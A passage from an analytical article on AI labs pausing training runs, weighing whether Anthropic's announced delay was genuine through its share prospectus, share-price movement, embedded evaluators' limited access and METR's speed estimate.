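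A company can pause on its own without breaking this law, and each of the four pauses was one company's own decision. The law may therefore have encouraged companies to pause separately, which is the kind of restraint that slows the race least. The White House accord lets companies meet to set safety standards, but a voluntary accord can't exempt them from a statute.

### What outsiders can check

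Tech Trenches points out that no one outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see when the run begins. But it also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement there could have brought lawsuits, so the prospectus is more credible than an essay. It also listed the delay among the risks to investors, five weeks before Amodei presented the delay to the public as an act of caution.

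Anthropic's share price isn't clear evidence of the motive for the delay either. The shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have decided that a reputation for safety was worth more than the six weeks of delay. But a company that compiles stock indexes added Anthropic that same day, which obliged some funds to buy the shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. If investors do reward visible caution, a sincere company and a cynical one would both announce a delay of about this size.

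Embedded evaluators could distinguish the two better than any announcement could. thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Laboratories can more easily control what written reports disclose. thezvi also says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and kept a separate policy for its own use.

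Even with limited access, METR was able to produce a useful estimate from inside Anthropic, which was that the company's progress had doubled in speed. This was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slower pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of information makes pacing easier to sustain. But one company's figure can't reassure the others, and Anthropic would need the same measurement from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers to tell whether any of them had slowed down with it.
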